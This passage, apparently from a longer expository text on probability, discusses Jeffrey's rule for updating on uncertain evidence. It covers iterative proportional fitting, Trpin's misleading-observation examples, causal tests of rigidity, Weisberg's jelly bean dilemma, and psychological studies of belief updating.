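Ben Mrad and colleagues settle the disagreement by giving the two kinds of input different names. "Not-fixed" probabilistic evidence replaces the old probability, but later evidence can revise it, as with a single use of Jeffrey's rule. "Fixed" probabilistic evidence must keep its value whatever arrives later about other variables, so a program has to reapply it along with each new finding. Fixed inputs give the same result in any order, but not-fixed ones generally do not. In the 2014 software review, Netica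 handled only the not-fixed kind, and BayesiaLab was the only program to handle both.

The factory survey from the previous section involves both kinds. For the factory as a whole, the figures for smoking and breathlessness are fixed, because learning the rate of breathlessness can't change a count of smokers. For Mr Flipo, one of the workers, neither figure is evidence against the other, so the program must hold both fixed while it enters them. It must then release them.

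A probability based on a glimpse should rarely be held fixed when new evidence arrives. If a detective's .5 for "left-handed" came only from evidence about handedness, and left-handed suspects are mostly men, then evidence that the thief was a woman should lower it, in this case to .489. Keeping it at .5 would ignore what the new evidence implies about handedness.

### Satisfying several fixed inputs at once

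The standard way to satisfy several fixed inputs is iterative proportional fitting, which statisticians use to adjust tables to known totals. It applies Jeffrey's rule to each input in turn and repeats the cycle until the totals stop changing.

Suppose, for illustration, that in a general model half of people smoke, and 60 per cent of smokers and 30 per cent of other people are short of breath. The survey sets the overall proportions at 10 per cent for smoking and 50 per cent for breathlessness.

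| | Start | Round 1, smoking | Round 1, breath | Round 2, smoking | Round 2, breath | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker, breathless | .300 | .060 | .091 | .075 | .076 | .076 |
| Smoker, not breathless | .200 | .040 | .030 | .025 | .024 | .024 |
| Non-smoker, breathless | .150 | .270 | .409 | .419 | .424 | .424 |
| Non-smoker, not breathless | .350 | .630 | .470 | .481 | .476 | .476 |
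| Total for smokers | .500 | .100 | .121 | .100 | .101 | .100 |
| Total for breathless | .450 | .330 | .500 | .494 | .500 | .500 |

The first step multiplies the smokers' cells by .1 ÷ .5 and the nonsmokers' by .9 ÷ .5. Breathlessness falls to .33, so the next step raises it to .5, which raises smokers to .121. The second round repeats both corrections, which are now much smaller. After two rounds, the total for smokers is off by less than a thousandth.

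The procedure converges if some set of probabilities satisfies all the inputs without giving a positive probability to anything that started at zero. The limit is the set with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting beliefs among those that satisfy the inputs. The order of the inputs affects the intermediate columns but not the limit.

The drawback is that the old conditional probabilities change. In the limit, about 76 per cent of smokers are short of breath instead of 60, and 47 per cent of non-smokers instead of 30. In a table of this size the odds ratio stays the same, so the odds of being breathless are still 3.5 times as high for smokers as for non-smokers. This result is sensible if something in the factory, such as dust, affects everyone's breathing. But if the smokers all work in an office away from the dust, their rate should still be 60 per cent, and the non-smokers'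 rate should be about 49.

Diaconis and Zabell call such methods "mechanical updating", because they save people from judging their new degrees of belief themselves. They warn that the answer depends on the measure of distance. If the four suspects again start at .25 each and the evidence puts both "left-handed" and "woman" at 1/3, proportional fitting gives a, b, c and d probabilities of 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9, a total variation of 7/36 from the old beliefs. Probabilities of 1/12, 1/4, 1/4 and 5/12 also satisfy both inputs, and their total variation is only 6/36. This example contradicts a theorem in Peng and colleagues' paper that proportional fitting always minimises total variation too. Their result about divergence is unaffected.

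Proportional fitting changes every cell of the full table, which has over a billion cells for a network of 30 yes-or-no variables. Peng and colleagues' main contribution is two algorithms that avoid working on the full table. The first converts each input into a likelihood ratio, enters the ratio in an ordinary network program, reads off the new probabilities and repeats. In the network with B and C, it reached .7 and .3 together after four steps. The second does the fitting on a small table of only the variables that have inputs, then passes the result to the network. With eight inputs in a network of 15 variables, the first algorithm took under one second and the second took 15.

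Sometimes no set of beliefs can satisfy all the fixed inputs. Suppose that in a model everyone with a certain lung disease is breathless, but 20 per cent of workers in one survey have the disease and only 10 per cent in another are breathless. Proportional fitting then alternates, putting the disease at 20 per cent after one step and close to 10 after the next. One remedy is to average the results in the cycle, which here puts both the disease and breathlessness at about 15 per cent. Peng and colleagues prefer to move each input slightly towards the current beliefs at every step, until the inputs no longer conflict. They proved that this converges for two inputs, and in their experiments it also converged for more. Finding out which survey is wrong would be better than either remedy.

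### Forty uncertain observations

Trpin argues that a long series of uncertain observations can lead a user of Jeffrey's rule to near-certainty in a falsehood, even when none of the observations is misleading. In his example, a microbiologist named Freya has a sample that contains one of two strains of bacteria. A characteristic is present in 75 per cent of the parts of a sample of strain A and in every part of a sample of strain B. The sample is strain B, but Freya starts by giving each strain a probability of .5. She then inspects 40 different parts, and each time she becomes .7 sure that the characteristic is present.

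The third column below shows the results under Jeffrey's rule. For comparison, the last column shows the results of treating each .7 as evidence that favours the characteristic by 7 to 3, as in Pearl's method.

| Inspections | Expected chance of the characteristic (Jeffrey) | Strain A, by Jeffrey's rule | Strain A, by Pearl's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .875 | .50 | .50 |
| 1 | .85 | .60 | .46 |
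| 5 | .80 | .80 | .32 |
| 10 | .78 | .89 | .18 |
| 20 | .76 | .96 | .04 |
| 40 | .75 | .99 | .002 |

Freya becomes 99 per cent sure of strain A, which is the wrong strain. Before her first inspection, her probability of finding the characteristic is .875, the average of .75 for strain A and 1 for the other strain. Moving to .7 makes the characteristic's absence more probable than before, and only strain A allows it to be absent, so she becomes more confident in strain A. The same thing happens at every inspection, because her probability of finding the characteristic is never below .75 beforehand.

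Trpin proves that this doesn't depend on her starting opinion. If her certainty about the characteristic is no higher than the lowest probability any hypothesis gives it, the rule leads her to favour that hypothesis. Even if she began 99 per cent sure of strain B, two inspections would bring her down to 53 per cent. With two strains, a certainty between .75 and 1 leads to a compromise. At .8, she would settle on .8 for strain A and .2 for strain B. She needs a certainty above .875 to end up favouring the true strain.

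Freya can reach a false conclusion even if her certainty varies. Suppose there are five possible strains, in which 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of parts have the characteristic, and the sample is of the 100 per cent strain. If her certainty alternates between .9 and .6, after 250 inspections she is 99 per cent sure that the sample is of the 75 per cent strain, because her certainties average .75. If her certainty varies at random between .7 and .8, she reaches the same false conclusion, but only after nearly 7,000 inspections.

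These observations may not deserve the label "non-misleading". Trpin calls an observation misleading only if it makes someone more confident of a falsehood than of its negation, and Freya always thinks the characteristic is more probably present than absent. But her probability for it was .875 before she looked. A move to .7 has a Bayes factor of 1/3, so if .7 is her considered opinion, what she saw counted three to one against the characteristic. Forty separate pieces of evidence against it ought to make her doubt strain B.

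Trpin answers that someone's prior opinion shouldn't decide whether evidence is misleading. He adds a case in which the observations do raise the probability of the truth. A die has either six blue faces or four blue and two red. It is in fact all blue, and an observer in dim light is .7 sure of blue after each roll. If the observer starts with a probability of .01 that the die is all blue, that probability rises to .1 but no higher, however many times the die is rolled. This is better than .01 but still a poor result.

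The die case has the same flaw as the original. Once the observer's probability for the all-blue die has nearly reached .1, they already expect blue with a probability of almost .7, so a new probability of .7 means they learned almost nothing from the latest roll. If the light favours blue by 7 to 3 each time, the new probability should be well above .7.

There is also reason to doubt Freya's steady .7 before the inspections happen. If she knows that every inspection will leave her at .7, then her .875 isn't the average of the values she expects to reach, and she breaks the condition that protected the gardener from the bookie. Trpin is right that following the rule correctly doesn't prevent the bad outcome, but the cause is a series of inputs that leave out what she already believed.

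Trpin's preferred remedy is to give up the assumption that people who have the same experience should end up with the same probability whatever they believed before. Wagner rejects this principle too. In Trpin's example, two people see a murky photograph of a die. One is .999 sure that all its faces are blue, and the other is .999 sure that all are red. If the photograph leaves each of them at .5 for red, Jeffrey's rule takes both to .5, although the photograph gave them no evidence. Trpin thinks they should keep their original opinions, and that people should use the rule only when they judge that an observation contains substantial evidence.

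One drawback he sees is that someone free to set the rule aside whenever its results look wrong could excuse any outcome. Another is that if people decide by asking whether an observation threatens a strongly held opinion, those who start out badly mistaken may never improve. He also considers a different rule, which gives extra weight to the hypothesis that best explains the evidence, but notes that anyone who follows it is open to a Dutch book.

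Bayes factors avoid the first drawback and most of the second. Freya would ask how much more often a part looks like this when the characteristic is present than when it is absent. If the ratio is 7 to 3, her first inspection should raise her probability for the characteristic from .875 to .942. Entering .942 in Jeffrey's rule raises the probability of strain B from .5 to .54, and 40 such inspections raise it to .998. She can use the same ratio whether she starts confident of strain A or of strain B. But she has to know how reliable her instrument is, and she can't work that out from the figure of .7 alone.

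## How can one tell whether the conditional probabilities stay the same?

Freya's corrected calculation still assumes that she learns about the strain from an inspection only through the characteristic. Suppose that samples of strain B also have a faint smell of almonds, and that she smelled almonds while she was looking. Then the probability of strain B given the characteristic has risen, and Jeffrey's rule with this partition gives the wrong answer, even if .942 is the right probability for the characteristic.

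Diaconis and Zabell regarded rigidity as a psychological matter that people have to check, or simply accept, each time they revise their beliefs. "Mathematics has nothing to offer here", they wrote. Valtorta and colleagues quote this remark and disagree, because they think the theory of Bayesian networks provides a test.

### What the user of the rule assumes

Jeffrey's rule needs fewer new numbers than starting afresh because its user judges the rest to be unchanged. For the shopkeeper's six combinations of colour and sale, starting afresh takes five new probabilities, since the six must add up to 1. Jeffrey's rule takes only two, for green and blue, since violet gets the remainder. The shopkeeper has judged that the candlelight didn't change the other three numbers, which are the chances of a sale for green, blue and violet cloth. If each of the six combinations is its own cell of the partition,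 rigidity can't fail, but the rule then needs five new numbers too.

Someone's beliefs can also be rigid when they shouldn't be. Suppose the candlelight shows a moth hole, but a careless shopkeeper still gives the cloth a .4 chance of selling if it is green. The shopkeeper's beliefs are rigid and coherent, and Jeffrey's rule correctly describes how they change. We could confirm the rigidity by asking how likely the cloth is to sell if it is green, both before and after the shopkeeper sees it by candlelight. But the answers wouldn't show whether that probability should have changed.

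To tell whether the conditional probabilities stay the same, it helps to ask whether the cloth's appearance by candlelight would still matter for tomorrow's sale if the shopkeeper learned the colour for certain. It wouldn't matter if the candlelight showed only the colour, but it would if the candlelight also showed a moth hole.

### Adding the evidence to the network

The graphical test puts this question in the form of a diagram. As in Pearl's method, we add a node for the evidence to a Bayesian network, but this time we draw an arrow to it from everything that directly affects it. We then ask whether the proposition we care about is independent of the evidence once we know which member of the partition is true. If it is, then for every member E1 of the partition

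P(A | E1 and the evidence) = P(A | E1).

The left side is what the probability of A given E1 ought to be after the evidence arrives, and the right side is what it was before. So the two sides are equal exactly when rigidity ought to hold.

One can often tell from the arrows in a causal diagram alone, using a criterion called d-separation. If a path between two variables runs through a third that causes one or both of them, learning the third's value blocks the path. If two arrows on the path point into the third variable, the path is blocked until one learns about that variable. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank may be unrelated faults, but either can stop a car from starting. Once the car has failed to start, finding petrol in the tank makes a flat battery more probable.

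In the cloth example, the colour influences both the chance of a sale and the look of the cloth by candlelight. The sale and the look are connected only through the colour, so once the colour is fixed, the shopkeeper can learn nothing more about the sale from the look. The probability of a sale given each colour therefore stays the same, and Jeffrey's rule applies.

Pearl extended the example with a case in which the rule fails. The observer now wants to know what type of candle is burning. The type of candle is independent of the cloth's colour, but both affect how the cloth looks, so their arrows in the causal diagram meet at its appearance. Seeing the cloth opens the path between candle and colour, so the probability of each type of candle given the colour can change.

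Some invented figures show how much difference this makes. Suppose that the candle is equally likely to be tallow or beeswax, and that tallow's yellower flame more often makes blue or violet cloth look green. The second and third columns give the probability that the cloth would look exactly as it did.

| Colour of cloth | This look by tallow | This look by beeswax | Tallow given colour, before | Tallow given colour, after |
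|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | .56 | .56 | .50 | .50 |
| Blue | .36 | .04 | .50 | .90 |
| Violet | .05 | .01 | .50 | .83 |

With these figures, the look gives the colours the same new probabilities as in Jeffrey's example. Jeffrey's rule would combine them with the old conditional probabilities and leave the probability of tallow at .5. It should be .7 × .50 + .25 × .90 + .05 × .83, or about .62. If the cloth is really blue, something made it look green, and tallow is nine times as likely as beeswax to have done so. The colour probabilities are correct in both calculations, so estimating them more carefully wouldn't remove the error. The observer needs a six-member partition that combines colour and candle.

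So a single look at a piece of cloth can be rigid for some propositions and not for others. In another example, from Valtorta and colleagues, a remote sensor reports the speed of a moving object, and the weather affects how well the sensor works. The object's position depends on its speed. Fixing the speed blocks the path between the position and the report, so an observer can use Jeffrey's rule on speed to revise beliefs about position. But the weather and the speed both affect the report. If the sensor reports a high speed and the object has hardly moved, the observer should suspect bad weather, and the rule would not make that revision.

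### How the evidence reached the person

Rigidity can fail even when someone becomes certain of a proposition. Yablo's *Fine-Grained Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a coin, and we become certain that Al's coin or Betty's landed heads. The old probability of three heads was 1/8 and the old probability of what we learned was 3/4, so conditionalization gives three heads a new probability of 1/6.

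That is correct if a curtain hid both coins and somebody held up a sign with the news. But suppose we saw one of the two coins land heads and couldn't tell whose it was. The other coin still has a 1/2 chance of heads, and so does Cleo's, so the probability of three heads is 1/4. The sighting depends on how the individual coins landed, not only on whether at least one landed heads. Someone who already knew that at least one landed heads would still learn something from the sighting, since it raises the probability that both did from 1/3 to 1/2.

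We can fix this in two ways while keeping the rigid rules. We can conditionalize on the more detailed proposition that the coin on the left landed heads, which gives 1/4. Or we can use Jeffrey's rule on the four ways Al's and Betty's coins could have landed, with 1/2 for two heads, 1/4 for a head from Al alone, 1/4 for a head from Betty alone and 0 for two tails. Yablo finds nothing definitively wrong with adding such details to the evidence, but prefers a rule he calls active conditioning. Under this rule, learning can change the probability of each way a proposition could be true, as well as the probability of the proposition itself. Active conditioning describes the change well, but, as with Jeffrey's rule, we have to supply the new probabilities ourselves.

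### Causes without descriptions

The graphical test can be used even in Jeffrey's favourite cases, where people can't describe what they saw or heard. It needs only a node for the experience and the arrows into that node, and people often know what causes what without knowing any probabilities. Schwan and Stern (2017), in *A causal understanding of when and when not to Jeffrey conditionalize*, apply d-separation to "ineffable learning", in which people learn something without becoming certain of anything they can express. They identify a new class of such cases in which it is irrational to use Jeffrey's rule, and they argue that their causal norm forbids it there while other proposed norms don't.

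The same reasoning applies to the listener who heard an actor read Shakespeare. The listener can't describe the voice, but knows that its sound depended on who the actor was, and that the actor's love for Vivien Leigh made no difference to the sound except through its connection with being Olivier. The path from love to sound therefore runs through the actor's identity, and Jeffrey's rule gives the right probability for love. Suppose the listener also wonders whether the record is worn. Wear affects the sound too, so its arrow meets the arrow from the actor's identity, and the rule with the partition "Olivier" and "Gielgud" may give the wrong probability for wear.

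The test can give the wrong answer if the diagram is wrong. If Freya forgets the arrow from the strain to the smell of almonds, she will wrongly conclude that the rule applies. Even with a correct diagram, the test can reject the rule when rigidity holds. Suppose tallow's yellow flame made blue cloth look green more often, but its dimness made people miss the green just as often. If the two effects cancelled exactly, the observer could learn nothing about the candle from the look, although the candle affected it in two ways. Causal theorists call such systems unfaithful, because the probabilities don't reflect all the arrows. Schwan and Stern discuss what the possibility of unfaithful systems means for the force of their norm. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence in the candle example, so an observer with no special reason to expect it should assume that the look is evidence about the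 candle.

An observation can also leave a conditional probability unchanged even when the diagram allows it to change. In the table above, green cloth looks the same by either candle, so the probability of tallow given green stays at .50. Rigidity requires the conditional probability to stay the same for every member of the partition, and it changes for blue and violet.

### When the lights turn out to be red

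This failure matters more when the neglected proposition could later discredit the evidence than when it concerns the type of candle, which few people looking at cloth care about. In 2009 Jonathan Weisberg argued on these grounds that Jeffrey's rule and ordinary conditionalization are both "inherently anti-holistic", where holism is the view that how strongly an experience supports a belief depends on a person's background beliefs.

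In his example, someone sees a jelly bean that looks red and becomes more confident that it is red, then discovers that the room's lights are tinted red. The discovery should reduce that confidence, but it can't if the person used Jeffrey's rule on the bean's colour. Let R be "the bean is red" and L be "the lights are red", with P for the probabilities before the look and Q for those after it. Suppose R and L are independent under P, which is reasonable because lighting doesn't change a bean's colour.

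1. P(L | R) = P(L | not-R), because R and L are independent before the look.
2. Q(L | R) = P(L | R) and Q(L | not-R) = P(L | not-R), by rigidity.
3. So Q(L | R) = Q(L | not-R), which means that R and L are still independent after the look.
4. So Q(R | L) = Q(R), and learning L leaves the probability of R where it was.

The proof doesn't use the new probability of R, so no choice of input avoids the result.

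In the example, half the beans in a jar are red, and there is a .1 chance that the lights are red. Every bean looks red in red light, and only red beans do in ordinary light. Someone draws a bean and it looks red.

| Possibility | Before the look | Revision on colour only | Revision on colour and lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bean, red light | .05 | .091 | .091 |
| Red bean, ordinary light | .45 | .818 | .818 |
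| Other bean, red light | .05 | .009 | .091 |
| Other bean, ordinary light | .45 | .082 | 0 |
| Total for red bean | .50 | .909 | .909 |
| Total for red light | .10 | .100 | .182 |
| Red bean, if the lights are red | .50 | .909 | .500 |

Both revisions give the bean a probability of .909 of being red, but they divide the remaining .091 differently between red and ordinary light. The revision on colour alone keeps the old ratio between the two, so most of the .091 goes to a bean of another colour in ordinary light, which couldn't have looked red. The revision on colour and lighting gives all of it to a bean of another colour in red light. If the person then learns that the lights are red, the first revision leaves the probability that the bean is red at .909, and the second returns it to .5. The second is right because looking red in that light is no evidence of the bean's colour.

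### Weisberg's dilemma

Weisberg connected this problem with the order in which evidence arrives. Most people want two pieces of evidence to lead to the same beliefs whichever comes first, and they also want background beliefs to affect what an experience supports. He argued that neither conditionalization nor Jeffrey's rule can satisfy both demands.

If we revise on colour alone, the result depends on the order in which someone learns things. Someone who first learns that the lights are red should get no evidence about the colour from the look, and should keep the probability of red at .5. Someone who looks first goes to .909 and, by the proof, stays there on learning about the lights. Giving the look the same Bayes factor in both cases would remove the difference. The factor would be 10, since the look raised the odds on red from 1 to 10. But then someone who already knows that the lights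 are red would also go to .909, although every bean looks red in that light.

The partition of colour and lighting satisfies both demands here. The look rules out a bean of another colour in ordinary light and doesn't change the ratios between the other three possibilities, whatever the person already knows about the lights. The person ends at .5 whether the look comes first or second. Wagner (2011) in effect gives this reply in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?* He argues that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to a partition on which rigidity clearly fails, and that with an appropriate partition, later discoveries can undermine earlier evidence as they should. The graphical test supports him, because the bean's colour and the lighting both affect the look, just as the cloth's colour and the candle did. A revision on colour alone was therefore never suitable for beliefs about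 the lighting.

Schwarz points out in *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* that the experience alone doesn't determine the partition. If someone knows the colour of a tablecloth but is unsure about the lighting, a look at the cloth may directly change only their opinion about the lighting. If they know the lighting but are unsure about the colour, it changes their opinion about the colour instead.

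This reply has drawbacks, because lighting is only one of the things that could make the look unreliable. The observer might be wearing tinted glasses, or somebody might have put a red wrapper round the bean. With a yes-or-no question for each of these as well as for colour and lighting, the partition has sixteen members, and every further question doubles the number of new probabilities the person has to judge. The partition will also leave out any factor that nobody had thought of, such as a drug that alters colour vision. In practice, a person who hears about such a drug can judge again how probable it is that the bean is red, but Jeffrey's rule gives no help with that judgement.

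Gallow (2014), in *How to learn from theory-dependent evidence*, traces the problem to this lack of guidance. What a person learns when the bean looks red depends on which theory about the lighting is true, and neither conditionalization nor Jeffrey's rule covers such evidence. Gallow's own rule, holistic conditionalization, raises the probability that the bean is red to .9 × 1 + .1 × .5, or .95, after the look, and returns it to .5 when the person learns that the lights are red. The variant that reweights the theories gives .909 and then .5, the same figures as the revision on colour and lighting. Unlike Jeffrey's rule, this variant derives the figures from the person's old beliefs, but only because the person can say what they would learn under each theory, which the listener with the record may not be able to do.

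*Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014) offers a less drastic reply. Weisberg's argument assumes that all the person's beliefs are rigid on the bean's actual colour, but a single use of Jeffrey's rule needs rigidity only for the proposition it revises. The person can therefore use the colour partition to revise the probability of the bean's flavour, but not that of the lighting. Suppose red beans have an .8 chance of being cherry and the others have none. The colour partition then correctly raises the probability of cherry from .40 to about .73, because the bean's colour and flavour don't depend on the lights.

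This solution limits the rule, which no longer revises a whole set of beliefs in one step. It also requires care when propositions combine. The colour partition gives the right probability for "the bean is cherry", but it gives "the lights are red and the bean isn't cherry" a probability of .027 (.10 × .273) instead of about .109. If the lights turn out to be red, the person also has to lower the probability of cherry, which they can do correctly only if they have kept track of how the colour depends on the lighting.

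Weisberg later extended the objection to two rivals of Bayesian epistemology. Ranking theory grades beliefs by how surprising it would be if they were false, and Dempster–Shafer theory allows evidence to support a group of possibilities without dividing the support among them. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, denies that undermining is a problem for either theory or for Jeffrey's rule. If he is right, the trouble comes from how people choose inputs, not from any one way of representing degrees of belief. The jelly bean example fits this diagnosis, because colour alone left out some of what the observer learned by looking, and any method that started from colour alone would have lost the connection with the lights.

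### Do people keep conditional probabilities fixed?

Psychologists have tested whether people keep conditional probabilities fixed when they revise their beliefs. Zhao and Osherson (2010), in *Updating beliefs in light of uncertain evidence*, asked participants in their first experiment to estimate the probabilities of events in Jeffrey's candlelight example. Their second experiment used two further scenarios, one in which keeping the conditional probabilities fixed seems justified and one in which it doesn't. The judgements roughly conformed to Jeffrey's principle. When they repeated the second experiment with 330 people recruited online, the results were very similar.

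The scenario in which rigidity seems unjustified is important because people who never reconsider a conditional probability would still do well on the cloth and tomorrow's sale. An experiment with only that kind of case couldn't distinguish them from people who had judged that looking at the cloth gave evidence only about its colour. Average answers that roughly agree with the principle also don't show whether any particular person got both kinds of case right.

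The old conditional probabilities are hard to measure. An experimenter usually asks people to suppose that E is true and say how probable A would then be. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, compared such answers with the probabilities people gave after actually learning E, which Bayesian theory requires to be equal. Zhao and colleagues found that supposing something changed people's opinions less than learning it did. So a conditional probability may seem to change during an experiment because people treat supposing and learning differently, even if the evidence bore only on the partition.

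Jeffrey's rule also requires people to average across the partition, which they do less well. In three studies, other psychologists gave people uncertain premises about animals, such as an 80 per cent chance that falcons have an ulnar artery, and asked about a conclusion, such as that robins have one. Jeffrey's rule and the law of total probability approximated the average answers well in some cases, but statistical analysis suggested that people concentrated on the parts of the calculation with the highest overall probability.

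The two findings are compatible, because ignoring a small term often makes little difference. Suppose falcons have a .8 chance of having the artery, and robins have a .7 chance if falcons do and a .1 chance if they don't. The rule gives .8 × .7 + .2 × .1, or .58, and someone who considers only the first term gets .56. If robins had a .5 chance of having the artery even when falcons lacked it, the rule would give .66, but the first term alone would still give .56.

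Further experiments on predictions from uncertain explanations found a stronger form of the shortcut, in which people ignored every explanation except the most probable one. A shopkeeper who reasoned this way would predict sales from the most probable colour alone. After the look by candlelight, that colour is green, and the shopkeeper would put the chance of a sale at .40, close to the .42 that the full calculation gives. Before the look, violet was the most probable colour, at .4, and the shopkeeper would have put the chance at .80 instead of .56. The look would then seem to halve the chance of a sale, even though the shopkeeper had kept all three conditional probabilities the same.
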